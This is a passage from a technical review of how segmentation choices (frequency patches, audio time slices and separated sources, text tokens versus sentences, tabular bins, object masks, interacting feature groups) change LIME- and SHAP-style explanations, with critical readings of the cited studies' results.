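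SHAPEX's results also depend on its settings. On the heartbeat data, SHAPEX found more of the marked points when it used more shapelets, but it also included more unmarked ones. Intermediate shapelet lengths worked best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number and length of shapelets and the threshold may need tuning for each dataset, and the method currently handles only one channel.

### Patch sizes in vibration and EEG data

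Engineers often look for machine faults in the frequencies of a vibration signal rather than at particular moments. In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore split the signal into frequencies, group neighbouring frequencies into patches and score each patch. They tried five patch sizes on simulated vibrations, a public bearing dataset and recordings from a gearbox.

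In the simulation, the components that identified each fault were known. Small and medium patches kept the components of two faults apart, but the largest patches made their contributions indistinguishable. One view of the data shows how often each fault's impulses repeat, which was 100 times per second for one fault and 125 for the other. The recordings last 0.2 seconds, which implies frequency steps of 5 Hz. A medium patch of four steps covers 20 Hz and can separate the two rates, whereas the largest patch of 16 steps covers 80 Hz and can contain both.

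For ordinary frequencies, the calculation took 11.6 seconds with the smallest patches and 0.4 seconds with the largest. Chen and colleagues conclude that patch size affects how detailed an explanation is but not whether it is correct. However, they base this on a visual comparison with the known components, and when a patch covers two faults, the explanation cannot show which fault the model used.

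SHEP also agreed better with SHAP as the patches grew. SHEP averages the effect of showing only one patch and the effect of hiding only that patch. This average is the exact Shapley value if no interaction involves more than two patches. With larger patches, more interactions fall entirely within a single patch, which probably explains much of the improvement. This improvement does not mean that explanations with larger patches are more faithful to the model.

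The SHEP experiments varied the patch size. In their study of turbofan engines, Solís-Martín and colleagues used both equal windows and minimum-error segments for LIME and SHAP, but they broke down the results only by replacement value, so the results don't show how much the choice of segmentation mattered.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used only one occlusion window length, a quarter of a second, on two-second recordings from 19 channels. The researchers found that scores over time were unstable across patients and across the five trained models, so they averaged the scores over time and reported the importance of each channel. The instability could come from the window or from differences between the models and brain recordings. Averaging over time removes most of the effect of window position, but window length still determines how much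 of the signal each test hides, and the researchers did not test other lengths.

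## How time, frequency and source segments change audio explanations

Most audio classifiers work on a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical one. Software makes the spectrogram by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows and measuring the energy at each frequency in each window. With a new window every 10 milliseconds and 80 frequency channels, a common setting for speech, the spectrogram has 8,000 cells for each second of sound.

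Researchers often segment spectrograms like photographs, but Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, point out two differences. Sounds do not cover each other as objects do, so two instruments can add energy to the same cells. A single note also has several harmonics, which appear as separate horizontal stripes, so its energy does not form one connected region. Every way of cutting a recording therefore leaves something mixed:

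| Segments | What one segment contains | What its score cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Time slices | All frequencies during a short interval | Voice and instruments heard together |
| Frequency bands | One frequency range for the whole clip | Events at different times |
| Time-frequency blocks | One frequency range during one interval | Sounds that overlap in the block |
| Superpixels | Adjacent cells with similar energy | Sounds that overlap in the region |
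| Separated sources | One voice or instrument for the whole clip | Different notes or moments |

Source-separation software splits a recording into tracks, such as voice and drums. The method hides a source by leaving its track out of the mix.

### Ten slices and up to 70,000 masks

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (2017), introduced SoundLIME, which applies LIME to time slices, frequency bands or time-frequency blocks. They used it to explain systems that detect singing in music. For a decision tree and a random forest, they cut each one-second excerpt into ten slices of 100 milliseconds, because shorter slices are hard to judge by ear. In one excerpt, only the first four slices contained singing. The three slices ranked most important included two of these four for the forest but only one for the tree, which suggested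 that the tree was responding to instruments. When voice and instruments sounded throughout an excerpt, time slices could not show which of them mattered. For a neural network, they used 24 time-frequency blocks, with six divisions in time and four in frequency.

Because SoundLIME's top segments changed between runs, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) tested it on a larger scale in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*. They took 400 excerpts from one music collection and 500 from another, and explained each excerpt five times at each of nine budgets, from 1,000 to 70,000 masks. They counted the different segments in each set of five top-three lists, where three would mean perfect agreement. They judged the explanations stable from about 50,000 masks, where the median count was four.

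Every excerpt had only ten segments, however, so a sample of 50,000 masks includes each of the 1,024 possible masks about 49 times on average. Running the model once on each possible mask would remove the sampling noise with about a fiftieth of the computation.

The 2020 study also varied the replacement values, using zero, the mean of the excerpt, its lowest value, the lowest value in the dataset, and noise, and the top three segments often changed as a result. To see which value worked best, the researchers made artificial excerpts in which singing filled exactly three of the ten slices. On the 656 excerpts that the network classified correctly, SoundLIME found all three slices in about 34% of cases with the mean, 24% with zero, 18% with noise and 7% with the excerpt's lowest value. Random choice would succeed in 0.8%. The slice borders matched the singing, so badly placed cuts did not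 cause these errors.

Neither paper tested the effect of the number of segments. The 2017 stability test used 24 blocks, and the researchers later described its explanations as stable from 5,000 masks. In 2020 they recommended 50,000 masks for ten slices. More segments would normally need more masks, but the two studies also used different networks, excerpts and standards of stability.

### A planted cause in 20 blocks

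Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, tested LIME on predictions whose cause they had introduced themselves. They made adversarial examples for a singing detector by making small changes to its inputs that were calculated to reverse its decisions. They then ran LIME on a grid of five time segments by four frequency segments, using 8,192 masks, which a preliminary test had suggested was enough for stable explanations.

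If LIME's top three blocks explain the new decision, the adversarial changes in those blocks should be enough to produce it. They were enough in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on how the researchers computed the changes and which way the decision moved. Choosing the blocks with the largest changes nearly always worked better. A stricter test used excerpts where changing a single block reversed the decision. LIME ranked that block first in fewer than half of them. The surrogate's R² was only slightly higher when LIME was right, so users could not rely on a poor fit to identify a wrong explanation.

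The adversarial changes lay exactly within LIME's blocks, so the failures do not come from block borders splitting those changes. One possible reason is that hiding a block removes both the adversarial change and the music in it, and LIME's score combines the two effects. A typical mask also hides about half of the blocks, and a small adversarial change may no longer work when so much of the music is missing.

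### Superpixels and a gap between two radio bands

Haunschmid, Chowdhury and Widmer (2019), in *Two-level Explanations in Music Emotion Recognition*, divided spectrograms into about 300 superpixels. In preliminary experiments, they found that LIME's instability was related to the number of segments, as the sampling theory predicts. They therefore used 50,000 masks instead of the default 1,000, but published no measurements of the effect. They chose Felzenszwalb segmentation over three alternatives because its regions looked the most reasonable.

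Regions that follow a spectrogram's visible structure can still give a misleading attribution map. In *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME*, Grimes, Church and colleagues (2020) studied a network that identifies electronic devices from the electrical noise they produce. The input was a spectrogram of voltage rather than sound, but the segmentation problem is the same. The researchers used Quickshift to divide each spectrogram into roughly 200 superpixels and recorded the three that LIME ranked highest.

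For a Wii U game console, the sum of the marked regions from 400 spectrograms was high across the whole range between features at about 25 kHz and 100 kHz, although the middle of this range contained no useful signal. Quickshift tends to place borders where the intensity changes sharply, so the informative bands lay at the edges of the superpixel. Because LIME gave the whole superpixel one score, the map marked the empty middle as strongly as the bands.

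To correct this, Grimes and colleagues added up the map over time and calculated how sharply the total changed from one frequency to the next. If LIME marks the region in 300 of 400 spectrograms, for example, the total jumps from 0 to 300 at the lower edge, stays there until the upper edge and then drops back to 0. The corrected curve peaks at the two edges and is zero between them. For the Wii U, the peaks matched real features of the signal.

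The correction would produce the same two peaks even if the network relied on the middle of the region. Quickshift places borders near strong features whether or not the network uses them, so a match between peaks and features is weak evidence that it does. Grimes and colleagues retrained the network 16 times and found that the corrected curves agreed much better than the original maps did, but some of that agreement may come from the borders, which do not depend on the network. Hiding only the bands, and then only the gap between them, would test which part the network relies on.

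### Separated tracks and frequency bands

audioLIME, the method that Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer propose, uses separated sources as segments. With four to six sources there are only 16 to 64 masks, so they ran all of them and had no sampling noise. They left out time slices, so each source has one score for the whole clip. A high score for drums does not show which beat mattered.

One test of audioLIME used classifiers that were deliberately trained badly. They had to tell guitar from piano, but in the training data drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. One classifier was 99.9% accurate on music with the same pairing and 12.6% accurate when the drums accompanied the piano instead. In the second case, audioLIME ranked drums first in over 99% of the "guitar" predictions, whether the tracks came from separation software or from the original recordings. The choice of separator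 therefore hardly mattered here, but the drums influenced the classifier so strongly that only serious separation errors would have changed the result.

*audioLIME* (2020) tests its method on two music tagging systems and compares it with SoundLIME. The two methods differ in what a segment contains and in how they hide it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either difference.

Source separation is little help with a single speaker. For speech emotion recognition, Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025) therefore use eight equal frequency bands between 0 and 8 kHz in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*. They interpret high scores in the upper bands as reliance on high-pitched sounds, which they associate with emotions such as happiness. But the fundamental frequency of the voice, which largely determines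 its pitch, lies between 90 and 255 Hz by their own figures. That range is entirely within the lowest band, so the scores cannot distinguish a high voice from a low one. Narrower bands below 1 kHz might, but the study used eight bands throughout.

### Experiments that change the segments

There is little controlled evidence on how segment choice affects audio explanations. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) come closest to a systematic test in *SPES*, a method for explaining speech recognition and translation. SPES divides a spectrogram into SLIC patches at three scales and scores each patch by how much the model's output changes, on average, when the patch is hidden.

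To choose the number of patches, Fucci and colleagues compared several combinations on 130 recordings, each 5 to 10 seconds long, using 20,000 masks. They judged each combination by the area under a deletion curve that tracks word errors, so a larger area is better here.

| Patches at the three scales | Area under the error curve |
|---|---|
| 500, 1,000, 2,000 | 92.9 |
| 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 | 94.6 |
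| 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 | 95.4 |
| 3,000, 3,500, 4,000 | 94.2 |
| 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 | 93.9 |

An intermediate number of patches gave the best result, but the differences are small. The number of patches mattered more when masks were scarce. With 1,000 masks on the speech recognition test set, 20 to 60 patches per second scored 79.7 and 400 to 600 per second scored 75.2. The coarser patches also did better on translation into German and Spanish. With 20,000 masks, the finer patches scored 92.5 in speech recognition. Fucci and colleagues did not report a score for the coarser patches with that many masks, so it is unclear how much finer patches help or hurt when masks are plentiful.

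Long recordings had a similar problem. For recordings up to about 20 seconds, explanations were better when the number of patches grew with the recording's length than when it was fixed. Beyond 30 seconds, the fixed number scored 7.5 points higher. At that length, the growing number reaches at least 12,000 patches per scale, but there are still only 20,000 masks. SPES now caps the number of patches at the count for a 7.5-second recording in speech recognition and a 5-second recording in translation.

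Hiding single cells gave a speech recognition score of 71.4. Hiding patches instead raised it to 90.7 with a near-regular grid and 92.5 with SLIC. Fucci and colleagues conclude that patches should follow the acoustic patterns, but the grid achieved about nine tenths of SLIC's improvement over single cells. A follow-up, *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), uses the same kind of patches to explain why a model chose one word over another.

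Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, changed the segment borders while keeping segment lengths similar. They used LIME to explain a system that recognises phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, in 630 recordings of the same sentence. One version of LIME used segments drawn by linguists, which averaged 78 milliseconds, and the other used equal slices of 70 milliseconds. LIME ranked the correct segment first for 49% of phonemes with the linguists' segments and 86% with equal slices.

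Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their scoring rule. Nearly 40% of the phonemes overlapped several slices, and a hit on any of these counted as correct. This rule helped random rankings only a little (12% against 9% for the top three), but it could help near misses much more, because a slice that crosses the border between two phonemes counts as correct for both. The experiment therefore does not show that equal slices are more faithful. Both versions also replace hidden segments with silence, and *Listening with Attention* (2026) warns that such masking can break the continuity of speech.

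More recent studies usually keep the segmentation fixed. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) scores 100-millisecond segments but hides one, three or five adjacent segments at a time, and its main results combine all three lengths. It also compares explanations with the annotated times of sounds and finds that masking tests can rank methods in the opposite order. On drum sequences, KernelSHAP was the best method by a masking test and the worst by the annotations. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) applies LIME and SHAP to bird song and judges the maps for one recording per class by eye.

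In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) divided each spectrogram into 25 blocks and redrew the borders 300 times per clip. Redrawing keeps the same sounds from always being grouped together, but they did not measure how much it helped. They mainly studied the values used to replace hidden segments, and found none that was neutral. When they replaced entire clips with the average energy at each frequency, one classifier ranked "mains hum" first for 857 of 1,100 clips. Hiding a longer segment probably adds more of this false evidence, so the effects of segment length and replacement value are hard to separate. A replacement value of zero means silence in this study but average energy in SPES, which normalises its spectrograms first.

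*GRIDEX* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares segmentations directly, but for a model trained to find traces of synthetic speech, not for a perturbation method. The model located the three most suspicious regions more accurately on a 4 by 4 grid than on about 40 SLIC superpixels. The grid also made the task easier, since picking three regions at random would find about 19% of the correct ones among 16 regions and 7.5% among 40.

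## How tokens, words, sentences and table bins change the scores

A text has more built-in boundaries than a picture or a recording because its writer has already divided it into words, sentences and paragraphs. Explaining a text model still requires choosing among these units. The choice affects both the resolution of the scores and how hiding a unit changes the grammar and meaning of the remaining text.

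### What remains after hiding a unit

Tokens can be smaller than words. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, mention that a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Take an invented text, "The spending plan was not good. It ignored schools.", and suppose a method deletes one unit at a time:

| Unit | Deleted part | Remaining text |
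|---|---|---|
| Token | "sp" | The ending plan was not good. It ignored schools. |
| Word | "not" | The spending plan was good. It ignored schools. |
| Phrase | "not good" | The spending plan was. It ignored schools. |
| Sentence | The first sentence | It ignored schools. |
| Paragraph | Both sentences | Nothing |

Deleting the token leaves a different word, "ending", and deleting "not" reverses the judgement. Deleting the phrase leaves the first sentence incomplete. Deleting the whole sentence leaves the text grammatical, but "it" no longer refers to anything. Putting a placeholder in the gap would avoid creating the word "ending", but the model may have seen few texts with placeholders.

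Miglani and colleagues recommend replacing a unit with a plausible alternative. In their example prompt, Dave is a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, FL. Hiding only "Palm" leaves a city that doesn't exist in Florida. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" puts a real city in the wrong state, so it may make sense to treat city and state as one unit. The score then measures only the effect of Palm Coast, Florida compared with Seattle, Washington, rather than whether the location matters at all.

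### Word scores and phrase scores for "not good"

Suppose a sentiment model gives a review a score of 0 when both "not" and "good" are hidden. Showing "good" alone raises the score to 0.8, showing "not" alone changes nothing, and showing both lowers it to −0.6. These are the attributions:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | "not good" as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
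| KernelSHAP | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Occlusion gives "good" a negative score because the word only appears next to "not", where it makes the review more negative. KernelSHAP also counts the case where "good" appears alone, so it gives the word a slightly positive score. Someone reading the KernelSHAP map word by word might conclude that "good" counted in the film's favour, although the phrase as a whole counted against it. The phrase score avoids this mistake but doesn't show that the negation was responsible. KernelSHAP's word scores add up to the phrase score here, but they may not in a longer phrase such as "not very good".

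Larger units can also hide effects that cancel. If the review reads "The acting was superb, but the plot was not good" and "superb" adds 0.6, the whole sentence scores 0 and looks irrelevant. Something similar can happen to single words in LIME, because it removes all occurrences of a word together. In a review that calls the plot "not bad" and the acting "not good", removing both occurrences of "not" worsens one judgement and improves the other, so the word may score close to zero.

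### Sentences against tokens in text classifiers

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) made an early systematic comparison of the two units in *More Than Words*. They applied SHAP to four text classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles.

One test compared two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights, so their explanations should be similar. For BERT on film reviews, the two copies had the same top 25% of sentences in 53% of cases, but never the same top 25% of tokens. Sentence-level explanations agreed better than token-level ones in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but token-level explanations agreed better for all four models on Wikipedia articles.

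A second test compared a trained model with an untrained one, whose explanations should differ. For BERT on film reviews, the two models' top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for top tokens. Zafar and colleagues count this in favour of sentences, but much of the difference could arise because a review has fewer sentences than tokens. In a review of eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences, and two unrelated rankings would have no top sentence in common 54% of the time. With 200 tokens, the top 25% is 50 tokens, and unrelated rankings would almost always share some. The 53% in the first test is harder to explain this way, since two unrelated rankings of eight sentences would have the same top two less than 4% of the time.

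Sentence scores also varied less when SHAP ran ten times on the same text and model, in every combination, as the sampling theory predicts. The budget of 2,048 masks plus two per unit can cover every possible mask for a text of up to 11 sentences, but only a tiny fraction of the masks for 200 tokens. Token scores added up within each sentence often varied more than the individual token scores. The stability therefore came from hiding whole sentences, and grouping noisy token scores afterwards can't reproduce it.

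In the last experiment, paid annotators labelled texts with 10% of the words highlighted, either as single words or as whole sentences.

| Highlighting | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly easier for people to use than tokens. However, neither direct comparison between the two reached their threshold for significance, and on film reviews people did best with no highlighting. The experiment measures how useful the highlights are to a reader, not whether they match what the model relied on.

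### Mixing sentences with phrases and words

A method can mix unit sizes within one text, using small units only where they seem worthwhile. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen, which does this for summaries and question answering. MExGen first scores whole sentences, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores these smaller units along with the remaining sentences. For summaries, the researchers split at most three sentences, into phrases of up to about ten words. For questions about a short paragraph, they split only the top sentence, into words.

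This saves many queries. MExGen's version of LIME, called C-LIME, uses ten masks per unit. For an article of 20 sentences and 400 words, scoring the sentences takes 200 masks. Splitting three of those sentences into four phrases each gives 29 units, which take another 290 masks. Scoring every word separately at the same rate would take 4,000.

To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked units by score per token, removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. A larger change is better. They compared their results with those of PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which groups tokens into clusters.

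| Data and model | MExGen with C-LIME | MExGen with occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP every time, but the two differ in their formulas as well as their units. MExGen with occlusion as its formula did worse than PartitionSHAP on both Flan-UL2 tasks, so mixed units alone do not guarantee a better result. C-LIME also beat ordinary LIME with the same units, so that advantage must come from C-LIME's algorithm, which never hides more than three units at a time.

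Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners whether they preferred sentence scores or mixed scores. The practitioners favored mixed scores by 56.2% to 43.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the film review, the sentence containing both "superb" and "not good" would score 0. MExGen splits only the top sentences, so it would leave this one whole and miss the two strong phrases inside. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *CafGa*, that the method can miss important parts of sentences that don't rank highest.

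### Segments that users draw themselves

The tool CafGa lets users mark their own segments and then runs KernelSHAP on them. In the paper's worked example, a customer dislikes raw meat, and a language model advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. With sentences as units, the two relevant sentences ranked highest, but the scores did not show whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish. When the user made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate segments, these also received high scores.

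The explanation's fidelity, measured by deletion and insertion, rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Some of this rise probably comes from using smaller units. CafGa plots the deletion and insertion curves against the share of words removed or restored. Removing a whole sentence also removes words that don't matter, so removing a phrase can change the output just as much with fewer words removed.

In the user study, ten people created explanations with CafGa, and four machine-learning experts compared them with automatic ones. Each expert chose the most helpful explanation from each of ten sets of three. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

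These percentages are rough because they come from only about 40 choices, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. The experts also judged helpfulness, and people may find an explanation helpful because its segments match their own reasoning. A user who keeps redrawing segments until the scores look right could confirm a wrong idea about the model. CafGa displays the deletion and insertion curves partly to guard against this.

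### Why long prompts favour sentences

When LIME explains a language model's answer, each mask usually requires the model to write a new answer, so the cost grows quickly with long prompts. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, therefore use sentences as LIME's units. They also argue that hiding single tokens damages the syntax too much. For a prompt of N sentences, their version makes

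$$\min(2^N,\,1000)$$

queries. A prompt of nine sentences has only 512 masks, but their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, which gives 32,768. LIME therefore reached the limit and needed 1,000 queries for nearly every prompt, even with these large units.

The paper's own method trains a separate network to predict which sentences matter. Training takes 20,000 queries, but explaining a prompt afterwards takes none, so the method uses fewer queries in total than LIME after 20 prompts. It was slightly less faithful than LIME in the main test, which measured how much better the selected sentences preserved a chosen statement in the answer than the remaining sentences did. LIME scored 0.131 for Llama 3.1 and 0.250 for Gemma 2, while the trained network scored 0.108 and 0.228.

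The prompts in this test were unusually well suited to scoring by sentence, because Rezaee and colleagues built them from Wikipedia tables and wrote each fact as its own sentence, such as "The debutyear is 1993." In ordinary prompts, one sentence often contains several facts, and a single score for that sentence can't show which of them the model used.

The choice of segments matters most when a user is looking for bias. In the prompt about Dave the lawyer, Miglani and colleagues scored the name, city, state, job and pronoun separately. The male name and pronoun made the model more likely to mention golf as a hobby and less likely to mention cooking. If they had scored the sentence about Dave as one unit, his name, home and job would have shared one score, and the user could not have seen the association with his name.

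Even when the segments are sentences, there can be too many for the number of masks. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace statements in long conversations back to the earlier messages they depend on. One method they use, ContextCite, hides sentences and fits a sparse linear surrogate. In one of their two collections, a conversation typically had 77 sentences, but ContextCite used only 64 masks. With so few masks, the surrogate gave most sentences a score of zero.

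### When words work better than sentences

Tang and colleagues also compared words with sentences for three other attribution methods, using Llama 3.1 on 20 conversations. All three use attention weights, which describe how strongly the model connects each token to earlier ones. Two use the weights from a run on the full text, and the third, AttnTrace, uses the weights from runs on random subsets of it. The comparison did not include ContextCite, the only method in their study that works like LIME.

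The results, measured by how well each method recovered the links between messages, depended on the method:

- **Average attention** worked better with sentences. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.16 higher on one set of conversations and 0.13 higher on the other.
- **AT2**, which learns how much weight to give each part of the model's attention, gained 0.11 from sentences on the first set but had mixed results on the second.
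- **AttnTrace** worked better with words. On the second set its F1 score rose by 0.07, and it found 28 percentage points more of the original sources.

Tang and colleagues suggest that attention often concentrates on punctuation and common words, and that scoring whole sentences evens this out. AttnTrace may benefit from splitting text into words because it can then include or leave out smaller pieces, but this takes so many more model runs that they consider it impractical. LIME and KernelSHAP do not use attention weights, so the explanation about punctuation and common words does not apply to them. Their situation is closer to that of AttnTrace, which needs more model runs when it scores words.

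### Bins in tables

In a table, each column is usually already a separate feature, so LIME doesn't need to group them. By default, it divides the range of each numerical feature into four bins, each containing about a quarter of the training data. To create a perturbed row, LIME picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from it. For each feature, the surrogate receives only a 1 if the new value is in the same bin as the original, or a 0 if it isn't. The bin edges therefore act much like segment borders.

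In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the limits of LIME's scores as the number of samples grows and proved that they depend on the explained row only through the bins its values fall into. These limits are the same everywhere within a bin but can change completely at its edge. In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they noted that the bins remove the obvious link between LIME's scores and the model's gradient.

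For a linear model, the score of feature j is its coefficient λ_j times a factor that depends only on the bins:

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\left(m_b-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{k\neq b}m_k\right)$$

Here p is the number of bins, b is the bin that contains the original value, and m_k is the average value that LIME draws from bin k. A feature that the model ignores has a coefficient of zero, so it correctly scores 0.

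Suppose a model adds 0.01 to its output for every $1,000 of income, and incomes up to $80,000 are split into four bins at $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000. If values are spread evenly within each bin, someone who earns $39,000 gets a score of −0.13 for income and someone who earns $41,000 gets 0.13, although the model's outputs for them differ by only 0.02. Someone who earns $21,000 gets the same score as someone who earns $39,000, but their outputs differ by 0.18. With two bins instead of four, the scores on either side of $40,000 would be −0.40 and 0.40.

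Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that LIME can give misleading scores for models that divide the data into regions, such as decision trees. For example, a tree that outputs 1 for incomes above $50,000 and 0 otherwise has its threshold in the middle of the third bin. LIME then gives incomes of $41,000 and $59,000 the same positive score of 0.17, although the tree outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

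## Methods that reduce the dependence on one segmentation

S-LIME, GLIME and SLICE reduce sampling noise but leave the segments unchanged. Other methods change the segments by drawing them around objects, grouping features that interact, averaging over many segmentations, or arranging the segments in a hierarchy.

### Drawing segments around objects

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which replaces LIME's superpixels with outlines from Segment Anything (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects. SAM generates masks from a 32-by-32 grid of points, and DSEG-LIME discards those smaller than 500 pixels. The remaining masks can overlap, because SAM may outline both a car and its door. DSEG-LIME therefore measures how much of each mask lies inside another and builds a tree with whole objects above their parts. The masks at the top level become the segments,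 uncovered pixels join the nearest segment, and LIME runs as usual. A user who wants more detail can then split the highest-scoring objects into their parts and run LIME again.

Knab and colleagues compared this with four ordinary segmenters on 100 ImageNet photographs and an EfficientNetB4 classifier. They tuned the other segmenters to produce similar numbers of segments, about 21 per image, and used 256 masks. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments with unusually high scores. The table gives the results for standard LIME. The size column shows the paper's compactness score, apparently the share of the image the explanation covers.

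| Segmenter | Images where removing the explanation changes the prediction | Images where the explanation alone preserves it | Size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 28.5 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 16.1 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 28.6 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 15.9 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 15.7 |

Switching to S-LIME or GLIME changed these counts by only a few images, so with this few segments the choice of segmenter affected them far more than the sampling method did. Repeated runs varied about equally with all five segmenters, as expected when they produce similar numbers of segments.

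SAM's clear lead in the removal test may come from its segments covering whole objects. If SLIC cuts a dog into six pieces, an explanation of at most three pieces leaves half the dog visible, and the classifier may still recognise it, whereas removing a single SAM segment hides the whole dog. The test therefore favours large, complete segments, even if LIME ranks the smaller ones correctly. SAM's explanations were also somewhat larger, though only slightly larger than SLIC's. When the explanation had to preserve the prediction on its own, watershed did slightly better than SAM.

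In a user study, 87 people rated explanations of 20 photographs from 1 to 5. Explanations based on SAM's segments averaged 4.16, and those based on Felzenszwalb's came second with 3.25. Participants judged how intuitive each explanation was for the predicted class, but they could not know what the classifier had used. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not match how the model works.

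LIMEcraft (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an area or upload a mask, then uses k-means clustering to divide the inside and the outside separately, so that no segment crosses the outline. It suggests numbers of segments that keep them similar in size, but the user can request more inside the outline for finer detail.

### Whether the model uses the same objects

The regions that look natural to people are not necessarily the ones the model uses. If a classifier recognises dogs by their collars, DSEG-LIME's first level will probably rank the whole dog highest, and the explanation would then look convincing but hide the shortcut. Splitting the dog into parts could reveal the collar, but only if SAM outlined it and the outlined area was at least 500 pixels (about 22 by 22). No level of the tree can isolate a cue such as fur texture or a faint shadow if SAM draws no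 border around it. In their Go experiment, Zheng and colleagues also found groups that the model used but expert players did not expect.

Object-shaped segments can still help if the model relies on an object that the segmenter outlines. In the document study, for example, the text boxes kept the revealing ID codes whole. Knab and colleagues expect DSEG-LIME to do worse where recognising the relevant features requires specialist knowledge.

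LIMEcraft offers a partial check by letting users edit a region and run the model again. In one example, a network gave a skin lesion a 55% probability of being a harmless mole. Changing the lesion's colour made the network 99.8% confident in a different benign condition. Removing the hair from the picture lowered the probability of a mole to 34% and made melanoma the most likely class. Hryniewska and colleagues write that removing the hair did not change the prediction drastically, but a change from a harmless mole to melanoma would matter to a doctor. These edits test the model directly, so the result depends on the region's outline and how the tool fills the gap, but not on how k-means divided the rest of the picture.

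### Grouping features that interact

Shapley Sets, a method by Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, searches for groups using the model's outputs instead of the appearance of the input. For two sets of features A and B, it checks whether

$$v(A\cup B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$$

is close to zero. This quantity is the sum of all interactions between A and B that involve no other features.

The search starts a group with one feature and tests it against all the others. If the result exceeds a threshold ε, the search splits the others in half, tests each half, and repeats until it finds the individual features responsible. It adds these to the group and tests the larger group against the remaining features. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n for n features, much more slowly than the number of pairs.

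For the dog photograph, testing the head against everything else gives 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so they interact. Testing the head against the body also gives 0.4, while testing it against the leash and lawn gives 0. The head and body therefore form a group, which does not interact with the leash or the lawn. The leash and lawn do not interact with each other either. The final scores are 0.7 for the head and body, 0.1 for the leash and 0 for the lawn.

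Occlusion and KernelSHAP give the same scores for these three groups, and so does LIME without its penalty. If groups are truly separable, every interaction lies inside one group, so no method has to divide an effect between groups. The effect of showing a group is the same whatever else is visible. Sivill and Flach use this to prove that a group's score equals its Shapley value when the groups are the players. The Shapley values of the single features also add up to the group's score, so group scores and single-feature scores no longer conflict. Merging two complete groups adds their scores, and the conflict returns only when a group is split.

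Sivill and Flach tested the search on three invented functions of seven features. Shapley Sets had no error, while ordinary Shapley values had average errors between 0.34 and 1.14. But the correct answer was the value of the whole group, so any method that divides that value among single features was bound to fail. Shapley Sets also beat KernelSHAP on three tabular datasets in a test that removed the top-ranked item. That item could be a group of features for Shapley Sets but was always a single feature for KernelSHAP, which Sivill and Flach acknowledge may make the comparison less reliable.

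The search can also miss interactions that cancel out. If the head interacts positively with the body and equally negatively with the leash, the first test gives zero and the search stops there. Shapley Sets runs its tests on inputs drawn at random from the data, which makes exact cancellation unlikely, but partial cancellation can still leave a remainder below ε.

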